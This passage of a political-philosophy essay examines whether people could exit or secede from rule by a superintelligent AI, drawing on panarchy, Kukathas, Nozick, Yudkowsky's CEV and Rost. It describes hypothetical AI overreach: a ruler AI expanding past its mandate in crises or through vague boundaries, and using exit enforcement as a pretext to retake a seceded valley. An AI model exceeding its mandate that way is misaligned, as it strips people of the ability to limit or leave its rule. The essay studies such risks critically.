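De Puydt wanted governments to compete for members within the same territory. Each community would open a "Bureau of Political Membership" and send every adult a form asking what kind of government she wanted. Once her answer was registered, she would obey that government's laws, pay its taxes, and have no more to do with the others than a Prussian had with the Belgian authorities. She could change governments for a small fee after a minimum term of perhaps a year. Anyone who could recruit enough members to cover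 the costs could found a new government. De Puydt compared the arrangement to divorce and to the way rival churches had come to coexist in the same town.

He thought people should be free to choose even a despotism, including one that "thinks for you, acts for you, sees everything". He meant this partly as a joke, but it describes a superintelligence quite well. Under his scheme, the 380 could register with the AI and the 620 with a government of their own, and the location of the border would not matter.

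De Puydt imagines a reader objecting that everyone would eventually pick the best government, leaving only one again. He replies that people's temperaments differ too much for that, and that if they did all agree, there would be nothing to complain about. That seems fair, provided they could still leave. But competition between governments is supposed to make each one treat its residents well, and it would do little to restrain a superintelligence whose rivals could never match its services.

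He also claimed that a person who switches affects nobody else, but he ignored the financial effects. If one government taxes healthy people to care for sick ones, healthy people can save money by registering elsewhere, and the government's costs per member then rise. The loss might not matter to an AI with enormous resources, but it would matter to a human government of 620 people.

De Puydt left some matters outside the governments that residents choose. Disputes between members of different governments would follow the principles that already governed relations between peaceful neighbouring states, and anything left over would go to the ordinary courts. Something like the federal government of Switzerland or the United States would handle interests common to everyone in a district. The competing governments would therefore need another government above them, and de Puydt says hardly anything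 about who would run it or how a person could leave it. Minorities too small to pay for their own government, including a resident who wants to leave alone, would have to join an existing one.

Hope and Ludlow's *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) proposes a modern relative of panarchy, in which communities govern themselves through shared digital records that no central authority controls. Its example of a gold mine shows why land is difficult. If nobody keeps track of who owns the mine, it belongs to whoever can seize it. Hope and Ludlow would decentralise the record, but everyone would still need the same version of it, because two governments can't each award the mine to a different owner.

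### Which rules could follow the person

None of these writers had a superintelligence in mind, so the rest of this section is analysis, not their proposal. A rule can follow the person if two neighbours can live under different versions of it and neither neighbour's version determines what happens to the other. Pension rules easily meet this condition. So do rules on which medical treatments a competent adult may choose, as long as her illness isn't infectious, and rules for contracts and marriages between people who have chosen the same government.

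An AI could let each resident choose a version of rules that human governments have to apply to everyone. It could make its idealized-values target optional, so that one resident could tell it to act on what she would want if she knew more, and her neighbour could tell it to give him whatever he asks for. It could also lecture one of them about her drinking and say nothing to the other. People could probably escape much of what they would dislike about a benevolent superintelligence this way, without moving any border.

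Other rules fail the test because neighbours share something physical. Suppose a farmer upstream belongs to a government that allows 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre of river water, and a family downstream belongs to one that allows 10. The farmer could then legally pollute the river beyond the family's limit. Infectious disease, land titles and which side of the road people drive on raise the same difficulty. So does violence, since a law against assault that bound only those who had signed up to it wouldn't protect them from anyone else.

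The line between the two kinds of rule depends partly on technology, so a superintelligence could move it. If the AI fitted a filter to the family's pipe, they could have their 10 milligrams whatever the farmer did. Water quality would then be a personal matter for drinking, but still a shared one for anybody who cares about the trout.

The AI could also vary a rule between people without letting them choose it. It might know each driver's reactions well enough to safely set one woman's speed limit at 90 kilometres an hour and her neighbour's at 60. But the neighbour couldn't register with a government that allowed him 90, because the people he might hit have a stake in his limit. Individually tailored rules could therefore look like panarchy even though every resident had the same ruler.

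Surveillance is a harder case. Even if the AI agreed not to watch people who had left, it would still see them on any street it watched for its own members. It could promise to discard what it learned about them, but they would have no way of checking, so surveillance can be a matter of individual choice only if they trust the AI.

### Settling disputes between members and leavers

If governments share a territory, somebody has to settle disputes between their members. Suppose the 620 register with a new government, the 380 stay with the AI, and every pair of adults in the valley is equally likely to have a dispute. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, 620 × 380 = 235,600 include one member of each government. So about 47 per cent of disputes would fall under neither government's own law and would depend on rules that neither party chose. This share grows as people divide among more governments,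 and with ten governments of 100 adults each it would be about 90 per cent.

This calculation suggests that whoever controls the common rules has a good deal of power, though it assumes that people quarrel at random, and members of one government might deal mostly with each other. Under a superintelligence, the AI would presumably control those rules. If it writes them, judges the cases and enforces the verdicts, the 620 have left its jurisdiction only in part. Each of them has 999 neighbours, of whom 380 are members of the AI's government, so the AI still governs about 38 per cent of her disputes. It would also judge its own members' complaints against people who rejected it.

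Alternatively, each person could answer only to her own government, so that neither government would rule the other's members. A leaver who blocked a member's road would appear before the leavers' court, and a member who blocked a leaver's road would appear before the AI. But anyone injured by someone from the other side would have to trust that side's judges, which is hard to accept when the injury is serious.

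Upper Silesia used a mixed commission with German and Polish members and a neutral president, and complaints could then go to the League of Nations. The valley could set up a panel with equal numbers from each side, but it would have trouble finding a neutral president because there are no outsiders under a sole world authority. It could choose one by lot from people elsewhere on Earth, though they would all be the AI's subjects.

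The AI could still establish facts, such as whose fertiliser reached the river, and carry out the panel's verdicts without ruling both sides. But it would rule both if it could change the common rules without the leavers' agreement, however many registers the valley kept. If it couldn't, and it enforced only the panel's decisions, it would be closer to a bailiff, though one that nobody could dismiss or resist.

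A person also gains much more by leaving with others than by leaving alone. If disputes arise at random, each of the 620 could settle about 62 per cent of her disputes with neighbours under the law of the government she chose, since 619 of her 999 neighbours would have chosen it too. The resident who registers as a government of one would have to settle all of hers under the common rules.

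## Protecting the individual inside a group that has left

Suppose the AI let the whole valley secede, including the 380 people who voted to stay. Some years later the valley's council bars married women from owning property or working away from home. A woman who objects may be one of the 380, or she may be one of the 620 and now regret her vote to leave, and the AI no longer has authority to overrule the council for her. Nearly every writer on the subject would at least let her leave. They disagree about what else the valley owes her, and somebody would have to enforce whatever it owes.

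### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks the valley owes her very little else. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. The society is the sea and its associations are the islands (Norton 2021, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*). Each association sets and enforces its own rules, and members who won't comply leave or face exclusion. The society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, no matter how illiberal any one island is.

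*Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) traces this view to the importance Kukathas gives to conscience. Some people sincerely reject equality, and a state that imposed it on them would make them live against their conscience. Kukathas therefore holds that no authority above the islands may impose its morality on them. He forbids slavery and physical coercion, but puts hardly any other limit on a community's power over its members.

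Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, whose village expects women to be wives and mothers. Nobody stops her from leaving, and she has never wanted to. Kukathas thinks she is free, even if she doesn't know that she could leave, because she has not rejected the life she has. He admits that his position leaves room for female genital mutilation and puts children at the mercy of their groups. He accepts this because he is more worried about giving a state the authority to decide what is right for people whose moral standards differ.

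That worry is stronger when the authority is a superintelligence. A government that meddles with a religious minority may lose the next election or run out of officials, but the AI would do neither. Someone who voted for independence could reasonably prefer a world with a few unjust villages to one where an AI corrects them all.

But Kukathas also argued, in a 1992 article, that people are really free to leave a group only if a wider society is open to them. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) writes that a right of exit depends partly on that society, and also on the character of the group and the status of the person who wants to leave. For the valley that seceded, the wider society is the AI's jurisdiction. That suits residents who voted to stay in it, but a resident who wanted neither government can only go back to the ruler she tried to leave, unless another seceded group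 will admit her.

### What a person needs in order to leave

Few people think that a state may mistreat its citizens as long as it lets them emigrate, yet members who complain about a group's rules are often told to love it or leave it, as the legal philosopher Leslie Green remarks in *Rights of Exit* (1998). Green argues that Kukathas can treat social groups differently from states only if leaving a group is so much less risky that its members need no other rights. Whether or not that is true of churches, it isn't true of the valley after the secession. Before it, a woman who broke with her neighbours' religion would have kept her house, her citizenship and her access to the courts, but now she would have to emigrate to leave the group.

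She has also lost access to an outside court. In *Thomas v. Norris* (1992), which Green cites, a Canadian judge found several Coast Salish men liable for seizing another Coast Salish man and putting him through an initiation he had not agreed to. If the Coast Salish had seceded, he would have had to sue in the courts of the community that initiated him.

The Hutterites are a Christian group whose colonies own almost everything in common. One colony expelled two members who had taken up another faith, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused them a share of the colony's assets. They were free to leave in Kukathas's sense, but they had little property after years of work.

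The political philosopher Brian Barry, another critic of Kukathas, sorted the costs of leaving a group into three kinds in *Culture and Equality* (2001). A government can't prevent some of them, such as a believer's loss of the rites of a church that has expelled her. It could prevent others but shouldn't. If her old friends no longer want to see her, they are using their own freedom of association. But if her employer sacks her for leaving the church, the government should step in.

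The costs that Barry would leave alone can still cause serious harm. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes an association that shuns one family and any white person who refuses to join in. Nobody breaks a liberal rule, but some people can't escape the group's power. In a valley of 1,000 adults, a few dozen determined people could shun almost anyone in this way.

The feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. In many groups girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and grow up expecting to defer to others, so a daughter would find it much harder than her brother to start again elsewhere. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, notes that Okin also thinks many sexist practices are too subtle for the law to catch. Many women also don't want to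 leave. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, points out that a woman who leaves often has to "leave her whole world behind", and that sending her relatives to prison rarely helps her.

Baccarini and Perhat make a similar objection with another example. Meliha lives in a closed village, much like Fatima's, and is deeply unhappy there. She stays because her community has misled her into thinking that she has no alternative. Nobody coerces her, so she seems to have all the protection that Kukathas requires. Even if she learned about other places, she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived, nothing in her upbringing would have prepared her for life there. Kukathas could reply that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises my wage doesn't wrong me by giving me more to lose if I resign. Baccarini and Perhat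 answer that the employer only makes staying better, while the policies of Meliha's community have made all her prospects outside miserable.

A superintelligence outside the valley could give Meliha much of what she lacks, including a vehicle, a house, an income and whatever teaching she needed. But it could not bring along the people she would miss, and it could not tell her about its offer unless somebody let the message in. An observer at the border could not distinguish Meliha's situation from Fatima's, because both stay.

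The AI should not act on predictions of what each woman would choose if she were fully informed, though it might claim that these let it tell the two apart. If it removed everyone it thought would rather go, Fatima could stay in her village only as long as the AI believed she really wanted to. It would be better to tell both women about the alternatives and ask whether they want to leave.

### Guarding the exits

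Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with what he called a framework for utopia. He thought people differ too much for any one kind of community to be best for everyone, so they should be free to found communities on whatever principles they like, try to attract members, and leave if they are dissatisfied. A community could be communist or puritanical, but the minimal state around it could not force anyone to live that way.

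Nozick asks the reader to imagine being able to create any world by thinking of it. The people in that world have the same power, so if they are treated badly they will leave for worlds of their own. A world lasts only if its inhabitants can't think of a better one to move to. He uses the name "east-berlin" for a world that forbids some of its inhabitants to leave.

Real communities are harder to leave, and Nozick expected some of them to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He wanted a central authority to enforce the framework, for example by preventing communities from invading one another. He set aside the question of how to control an authority that strong, because he had nothing to add to existing work on federations and checks and balances. A superintelligence makes that problem much harder, because checks and balances depend on other institutions being able to resist the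 central authority.

The blogger Scott Alexander described such an authority in more detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A central government called UniGov stops wars, pollution that harms other colonies, and broadcasts into colonies that don't want them. Its most important task is to look after children who don't fit in. If a conservative Christian couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to the nearest UniGov embassy and get a free flight to another colony. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns the city.

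In Alexander's scheme, every child also has to take a class from a UniGov representative about the other colonies and how to ask to leave. The capital has to admit anyone who wants to live there, so people who leave have somewhere to go.

He doubts that many people would use these rights. Americans can move to Canada, or between fifty states with quite different laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and houses where they are. This weakens his hope that oppressors will relent when their workers can leave, which depends on enough workers being willing to go.

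UniGov's punishment is badly designed because burning the city would probably kill the daughter's family and anyone else waiting for a chance to leave. To protect her, UniGov needs only enough force to bring her out.

### Freedoms that nobody can sign away

Hope and Ludlow would make each self-governing community, rather than a central guard, responsible for ensuring that its members can leave, keep the resources they need to do so, and get information from outside. Members can't waive these protections. A community may ban music, for example, but its members can't know what they are giving up unless they can step outside and hear some. Hope and Ludlow conclude that nobody can forfeit the right to know about other communities, because without it the right to leave would mean very little.

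The community may still describe the outside world as depraved. Hope and Ludlow doubt that access to it would destroy a strict community, since Hasidic Jews and Mennonites have survived among people who live quite differently. They also suspect that a culture isn't worth preserving if it can survive only through forced ignorance.

They apply the same reasoning to someone who volunteers to be a slave. He would have to remain able to learn about other ways of life, and he might have to set aside enough money to start again elsewhere. Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. The disagreement is about how far a person's choice may bind her twenty years later. Baccarini and Perhat find Michael Otsuka's egalitarian archipelago more promising than Kukathas's, but too unstable. Otsuka thinks that a voluntary choice can create lifelong obligations. Crooked Timber's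 *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* objects that the law already limits what people can promise, since bankruptcy releases them from hopeless debts and divorce from bad marriages. The objection seems right, and it applies to the valley too. Someone who voted for independence at 25, after a heated campaign, should still have the right to change her mind at 45.

A member who leaves may still lose most of what she owns. Hope and Ludlow imagine someone who has paid into her community's retirement programme all her life and holds her savings in the community's currency. If nobody outside accepts that currency, she can take her savings with her and still be ruined. Hope and Ludlow think members should be free to leave with what they have acquired, but concede that some of it will always be impossible to take.

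A community also has an understandable reason to resist paying people who leave. Suppose the valley's 1,000 adults jointly own a hydroelectric plant worth 30 million euros, or 30,000 each. If 100 of them leave and claim their shares, the other 900 have to find 3 million euros, about 3,300 each, because they can't sell a tenth of the plant. Some of the 900 may decide to leave before the next such bill. The AI could pay the leavers itself, so that the valley lost no money. But it would then be paying people to abandon a government that had rejected its rule, so the valley and the AI should fix the amount before the secession, at no more than a leaver's fair share.

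### Article 13 as a condition of secession

Altman and Wellman's capacity test gives the individual some protection. It requires a new state to be able to protect certain rights, and Angell and Huseby's list of these includes the right to leave any country, from Article 13 of the Universal Declaration. Under this test, a group that intends to stop its members from leaving therefore has no right to secede.

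The list also covers much of what Kukathas's critics ask for. Article 16 requires free consent to marriage, Article 17 protects property, Article 19 covers information from abroad, and Article 26 covers schooling. But the list doesn't guarantee that any other country will let a person in. To fix this, the AI could promise before the valley left to admit anyone who asked.

The condition presumably still applies after secession. Angell and Huseby think Spain would forfeit its claim to self-determination by silencing the Catalans. If so, a new state would forfeit its own claim by preventing its citizens from leaving. The UN Human Rights Committee took a related view in 1997, when it said that the people of a territory keep their rights under the Covenant even if their state breaks up.

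If the council blocks the road, the valley loses its claim to be left alone, but the road is still blocked. If an ordinary state did this, its neighbours might protest or impose sanctions. Here the only outside power may be the AI. If the AI enforces Article 13, it keeps some authority inside the valley, so the valley has not wholly left its jurisdiction. If nobody enforces it, the woman who wants to leave may be trapped.

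How much independence the valley gives up depends on which of her needs the enforcer must meet.

| What she needs | What the enforcer must be able to do inside the valley |
| --- | --- |
| A place that will admit her | Nothing |
| Money to start again | Nothing, if the AI pays |
| Freedom from force | Escort her to the border |
| Knowledge of the alternatives | Speak to her in private |
| A decent education | Inspect the schools, and perhaps change them |

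Granting the enforcer every power in the table might give her a realistic chance of leaving, but an enforcer that controls the schools will shape how people in the valley think. The AI could also use the rule as a pretext for taking the valley back, since it would need to find only one person in a thousand who had been pressured to stay. The agreement to secede should therefore list the enforcer's powers, and the AI shouldn't be able to add to them whenever it thinks of another obstacle to leaving.

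### Inspection, transport and treaties

Inspectors could visit the valley each year and ask people in private whether they want to leave. Interviewing a sample wouldn't be enough. If the council were holding one person captive and inspectors interviewed 100 of the 1,000 adults, chosen at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of interviewing the captive. If the council were holding five people, the chance of interviewing at least one would be about 41 per cent.

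But the inspectors could see everyone. Half an hour with each adult would take one person 500 hours, or about twelve and a half weeks of full-time work. Human inspectors could do this, so the AI would not need to enter the valley. When the International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners, it similarly asks to see all of them, talk to them without guards present, record their names and come back. Recording names makes it harder for the council to hide somebody, and returning lets the inspectors find out whether anyone suffered for talking to them.

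A standing offer of transport would intrude less, since the AI would do nothing until somebody asked. That person would still have to reach the vehicle and then the border. In 1989 thousands of East Germans took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague, and trains took them to the West after the governments reached an agreement. Cardinal Mindszenty, who took refuge in the American embassy in Budapest in 1956, didn't leave Hungary until 1971. An embassy in the valley would therefore need a guaranteed route out.

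The offer alone wouldn't help a woman whose husband locks her in, or one who believes the council's stories about what happens to people who leave. Inspectors could find both women. The AI could then take any adult who asked to leave from their door to the border, using force only against people who physically blocked the way.

This arrangement is hard to apply to people accused of crimes. Suppose a man who has beaten his neighbour calls for the vehicle. If the AI takes him away for good, the valley can't enforce its criminal law. But if the AI refuses to move anyone who faces a charge, the council can stop people from leaving by charging them. East Germany made unauthorized departure a crime. Many extradition treaties require a state to hand over a suspect only if both states treat the act as a crime. The AI could follow a similar rule and send the man back to stand trial for assault, but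 not for leaving or for breaking the valley's religious rules.

If several communities had left, they could instead guard one another's exits by treaty. Hope and Ludlow favour something like this, in which communities would form a temporary alliance against one that blocked its exits, isolate it until the threat had passed, and then disband. This would keep the AI out, but it would also isolate the captives, and a community that wants little contact with the world might not mind being isolated. The allied communities might also collude, as European states and countries of transit do in Macklin's account of exit controls. Ten small communities, each afraid of losing members, could agree to send one another's runaways home.

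Other communities that have left might be more useful as judges. A panel drawn from them could decide whether the valley had wrongly held somebody, and the AI would act only on the panel's verdict. The first community to leave would have no such panel, so its independence would depend most on the AI's restraint.

If these limits held, the valley would govern itself but couldn't stop people from leaving, a power Altman and Wellman never argued it should have. That seems a reasonable restriction for the sake of protecting its members, although the valley couldn't do much if the AI exceeded its powers.

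### Children born after the exit

Children born in the valley after it leaves had no vote on leaving. If about 16 people come of age each year and the same number of adults die, after thirty years about 480 of the 1,000 adults will be people who were too young to vote or not yet born at the time of the vote. Spooner argued that the makers of the Constitution could not bind their descendants, and the same is true of the valley's founders.

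These younger adults may never have been outside the valley, so an AI's promise to take back only its former subjects would not cover them. The AI should extend the offer to anyone born in the valley, however many generations later.

People can use the offer only if they know about it. Nozick thought children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives, but saw that a strict community might not want its young people to hear of a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He did not resolve the problem. Otsuka gives parents a duty to preserve their children's ability to choose and to leave. Hope and Ludlow ask whether a community may refuse to let a seventeen-year-old go, and at what age it must stop refusing, but they leave the answer to each community, whose members have the most reason to keep her.

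Courts have not always sided with the child either. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which Green also cites, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, although the state required it until age sixteen. One justice objected that the Court should have asked the children what they wanted. Altman and Wellman's list doesn't settle such cases, because Article 26 also gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education.

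Alexander's compulsory class seems a fair compromise, as long as it is short and the AI doesn't teach it. A superintelligent teacher could probably persuade most teenagers to leave, or to stay, without saying anything false. The valley could invite two people to teach it together, one who grew up there and left, and one who moved in from outside.

Children could leave without anyone's approval at eighteen or any time later. That would be too late for a girl whose parents plan to marry her off at fifteen, so from the age of about twelve, children could talk to the inspectors alone, and a panel could let a child leave early if she was in danger.

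A mother who is free to leave may stay because of her children. Under the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction, a country normally returns a child whom one parent has wrongfully taken there, and the courts of the child's home country decide custody. If the AI followed that rule, a valley court that always favoured the parent who stayed could keep many mothers from leaving. If the AI ignored it, either parent could remove the children and leave the other with no remedy. The mixed panel would be a better judge of custody than either side. It could also listen to the child, since the Convention already lets a court refuse to return a child who objects and is mature enough for her views to count.

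Some injuries happen before a child can ask to leave. If a community performs genital cutting on girls at six, a free flight out at eighteen doesn't undo the harm. Kukathas's position tolerates the practice, but Altman and Wellman's list includes special care for children and a ban on cruel treatment. To protect these girls, the agreement would have to ban irreversible bodily harm to children as well as barriers to leaving, and let doctors from outside the valley examine the children.

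## Whose refusal counts in proposals for superintelligent rule

An agreement that lets the valley leave and keeps its exits open is useful only if the AI honours it, which depends on what its builders designed it to do. Several people have proposed goals for a superintelligence, or ways for human institutions to limit it. These proposals largely determine whose objections the AI must take into account, but they contain little about leaving.

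People can also refuse before the AI exists. Rost reports that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, and that more than 133,000 people had signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for international action against uncontrolled development. Some prominent researchers also think it wrong to build a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. If that means the consent of every person, the resident who wants to live alone could stop the project by herself, while a majority vote might leave billions of people under a ruler they voted against.

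### How disagreement counts in Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* would have an AI act on people's idealized wishes where those wishes agree across humankind as a whole. The agreement is stronger when more people share a wish, and when they hold it with more emotion or a more settled philosophy. It is weaker when more people actively disagree, though "muddled" (self-contradictory) disagreement counts for less. For example, someone's wish for a banana is muddled if she would refuse one when offered and complain if she didn't get one.

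Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also thinks that agreement should be easier to counter than to create, and that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand, he thinks that wouldn't justify urging people to eat cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

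Under these rules, blocking an action takes less consensus than approving one. But a successful objection blocks the action for everybody rather than exempting only the people who objected. The 620 who voted to leave are about one in 13 million people, so their wishes would hardly affect a count of all humanity.

It's also unclear whether the 620 are blocking an action or proposing one. If the AI regards governing the valley as an action, the 620 are trying to block it, which requires less agreement. If it regards its rule as the status quo, letting the valley go is the new action, which requires more. The AI would presumably decide which description applies.

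The 620 could still succeed if enough other people cared about them. Billions of people who want to stay might, on reflection, want others to be free to leave, and the AI would then create a right to leave because humanity wanted one. That may be the strongest point in favor of Yudkowsky's proposal on this subject.

The rules about agreement might not apply when agreement matters most, however. Yudkowsky distinguishes the "initial dynamic", the process the AI starts with, from a "Nice Place to Live", the world people might choose afterwards. The initial dynamic only has to find out what humanity wants, and humanity may want to replace it. He first wrote the rules about agreement for the initial dynamic, then decided they should apply mainly to the later world. If every change required a compromise, removing that requirement would too, and people might never escape the programmers' first attempt.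 He therefore thought a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the starting process entirely. That would help humanity correct a mistake, but it would also let a large majority override the minority's objections when it writes the permanent rules.

### An exit for humanity but not for a person

Yudkowsky complains that other people's plans for AI morality have no emergency exit in case the programmers are wrong. In his own plan, the AI replaces itself with something people want more, or shuts down, if humanity's extrapolated wishes are that nobody should act on them. Only humanity as a whole can leave this way, because the initial dynamic gives no person, community or people an exit of its own.

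Yudkowsky would give a few individuals a veto before the AI started. The programmers could refuse to go on, and they might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to approve or reject the predicted outcome. None of them could change the outcome, and he would allow perhaps three attempts at a design. He isn't sure that anyone should look at the outcome, because every future contains something that would horrify people today, much as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

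Once the AI is running, nobody has a special role. Yudkowsky doesn't think it has moral authority, so a person who disagrees with it needn't change her mind, but her disagreement doesn't oblige it to do anything. He guesses that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would harm them by discouraging them from working out their own philosophies. A resident who asked why she couldn't leave might therefore get no answer, whereas the Human Rights Committee requires officials to give reasons for stopping someone from leaving a country.

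Yudkowsky includes an exchange with a reader who worries about this kind of coercion. He admits that if 80 per cent of humanity wanted one thing and 20 per cent another, the majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority. He asks whether a small group's belief in an inalienable right should have power over people who don't share it, and the reader answers that it should have power only over that group. Yudkowsky replies that this would already be a system built around individuals, and he has several arguments against starting with one.

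Yudkowsky's main argument is that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back. If each person's wishes controlled only her own affairs, no process could rewrite the rules about how people affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. The programmers would also have to define an individual correctly the first time, whereas a collective system could decide later whether to include chimpanzees. An AI that acted only on a baby's own extrapolated wishes might also not raise her to be an ordinary adult, since the expectation that she will become one comes from her parents and genes, not from her. Yudkowsky says he would favour starting with the individual system if people could move from it to a collective one but not the other way.

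His argument about reversibility considers humanity as a whole. For the 20 per cent whom the others might disenfranchise, the collective system is the irreversible one, because they would have no vote to change it. Yudkowsky also expects that the AI's successor might include a Bill of Rights that binds people forever, even if they later change their minds, so a collective system can make permanent choices too.

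The arguments about infants and the definition of an individual are also weaker against a right to leave than against a system built entirely on individual wishes, because letting a competent adult leave doesn't require a theory of what babies want. The right does need limits, though. Yudkowsky worries that selfish voters might let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, and an unconditional right to leave would permit much the same thing.

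Yudkowsky would still refuse to write even a limited right to leave into the initial dynamic, because he thinks programmers who insert their own moral opinions are taking over the world. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. That is a good reason for modesty, but leaving the right out is also the programmers' choice, and he concedes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The omission will do no harm if humanity's extrapolated wishes are generous, but if they are cruel, the minority will need the right and won't have it.

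### A parliament of simulated delegates

A later version of the proposal, from 2016, replaces the search for agreement with bargaining. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg 2023) describes it as a simulated parliament in which each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. In the version Cederborg analyses, they vote once, on which successor AI to build. The method adapts an idea that Bostrom published in 2009, originally to help someone who is unsure which moral theory is right.

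The delegates have to act as if the vote would be settled by a lottery in which a proposal with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but the pretence gives larger groups a reason to bargain with smaller ones. Without it, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

The pretence would probably help the 620. The other delegates would gain very little from their votes, but would also give up very little by granting what they want, so the parliament might well agree on an AI that leaves one valley alone. The resident who wants to leave by herself could bargain for her house in the same way, whereas in Yudkowsky's original version her disagreement would make no noticeable difference to the total.

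But Cederborg objects that the pretence also rewards people who want to hurt others. He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and morally deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer, and the heretics' delegates must act as if the fanatics might win. To avoid that risk, the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser punishment, and everyone votes for it.

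Suppose the fanatics are one in a million, and the worst punishment the AI can devise does a billion units of harm to each heretic. A one-in-a-million chance of that is as bad, on average, as a guaranteed 1,000 units. The heretics therefore gain by accepting a guaranteed punishment of 900, and the fanatics will accept it too if they prefer punishing every heretic for certain to gambling on a harsher punishment. If the AI devises a punishment ten times worse, the heretics will accept 9,000. The compromise gets worse as the AI gets better at devising punishments, so the 620 would do better in a parliament where nobody wants to hurt them.

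Cederborg's example involves astronomical numbers of tormented minds, which some readers focused on. A reviewer on LessWrong, where the post appeared, thought the same problem could arise among five people dividing up cake and spankings if one of them is a sadist. Cederborg says that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade, and that Yudkowsky has described it in a 2023 addition to the page that sets out the proposal.

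### A veto over other people's wishes

Cederborg traces the problem to how the AI adopts preferences about a particular person, whom he calls Steve. Billions of other people determine which ones it adopts, and Steve has practically no say. Cederborg proposes that the AI take a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for his well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. The rule would apply to everyone equally. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve fails both tests, so their delegates could no longer threaten him with it.

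He thinks the same weakness affects any AI designed to do what a group wants, including one that follows majority votes. He admits that his argument won't move someone who hates all humans or doesn't care what kind of AI people launch. But most people would presumably want some influence over how a superintelligence is disposed towards them.

The rule gives each person a veto over what the AI may want for her, but not a right to leave. Her wish to leave would count for no more than before. An AI that bore her no ill will could still tax her, watch her street and refuse to exempt her house. Cederborg's post doesn't discuss leaving.

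The part of the rule about well-being could even help to keep her under the AI's rule. If her neighbours sincerely believe that she would be safer there, their wish that she stay counts as concern for her well-being, so the AI may take it into account without her approval. She could block a neighbour's wish to punish her for leaving, but not a neighbour's wish to protect her from the consequences. Dropping the well-being test would fix this. A competent adult would lose little by it, because the test makes a difference for her mainly when she objects. She would approve of her sister's wish that someone pull her out of a fire, for example, so the AI could still act on it.

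It is also unclear which preferences count as being about her. Someone may want the AI to govern the whole Earth, where she lives, without ever having heard of her. If that preference counts as being about her, she can veto it as far as it concerns her, which gives her something close to a right to leave. If it doesn't count, the rule doesn't help her with the question she cares about most.

### The institutions that can refuse in Rost's case

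In Rost's mild case, where the AI has only a narrow mandate, human institutions have the power to refuse. They can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, which also requires their periodic renewal. Rost doesn't give individuals or communities a right to opt out, or discuss whether they should have one.

Subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to do a job should do it, gives communities some standing to refuse. Rost separates two parts of this principle. The first concerns who can do the job effectively and tends to favour the AI, which by assumption can do almost anything better than a town or a nation. The second concerns the value of self-government, which can give a community a reason to keep a decision local even if the AI would decide better.

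Rost describes three ways the AI's powers might grow anyway. Legislatures might be so impressed by its work that they keep giving it more powers, it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and people might approve afterwards, or it might expand because the boundaries between tasks are vague. Rost would respond with a rigid constitution, crisis rules written in advance and an independent body to rule on boundaries. The first way is the most awkward for dissenters because every step is democratic. A resident who voted against ten transfers of power and lost each time could end up living under something close to a sole world authority that nobody had proposed.

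The European Union shows how weak a community's objection can be. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law should be left to the member states. If the objections amount to at least a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may keep it unchanged. Objections first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments opposed a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments in the Council, not because the parliaments were right.

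Periodic renewal could give communities more power than that, depending on a detail Rost leaves open. If the valley's council refused to renew the AI's role, the role might end everywhere, which would give 1,000 adults a veto over billions of people. It might continue everywhere because most other councils had renewed it, in which case the valley's refusal would have no effect. Or it might end only in the valley. In that case, each renewal would also be a vote on leaving, although the 380 would still have to accept the result.

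Individuals have standing mainly through Pettit's requirement of non-domination, under which citizens must share equally in controlling whoever has power over them. An equal share of control gives no one a veto or a way to leave. Rost adds that a formal power to override the AI is not enough if people can't use it in practice, and Sharp argues much the same about a formal right to leave.

Rost mentions an arrangement in which several superintelligences with different objectives check one another, but doesn't analyse it in detail. This might help someone who wants to leave more than any constitutional limit on a single AI would, because she would have another government to go to, if it accepted her and the AIs hadn't agreed to return one another's residents.

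### A separate utopia for each person

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person a separate utopia, which an AI advocate would shape around that person's extrapolated wishes. The utopias would be simulations, so people wouldn't have to compete for the same land, but this is less attractive to someone who wants her actual house. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and using one person's utopia as a weapon against another. Roko suggests that people might negotiate these rules with the help of AIs.

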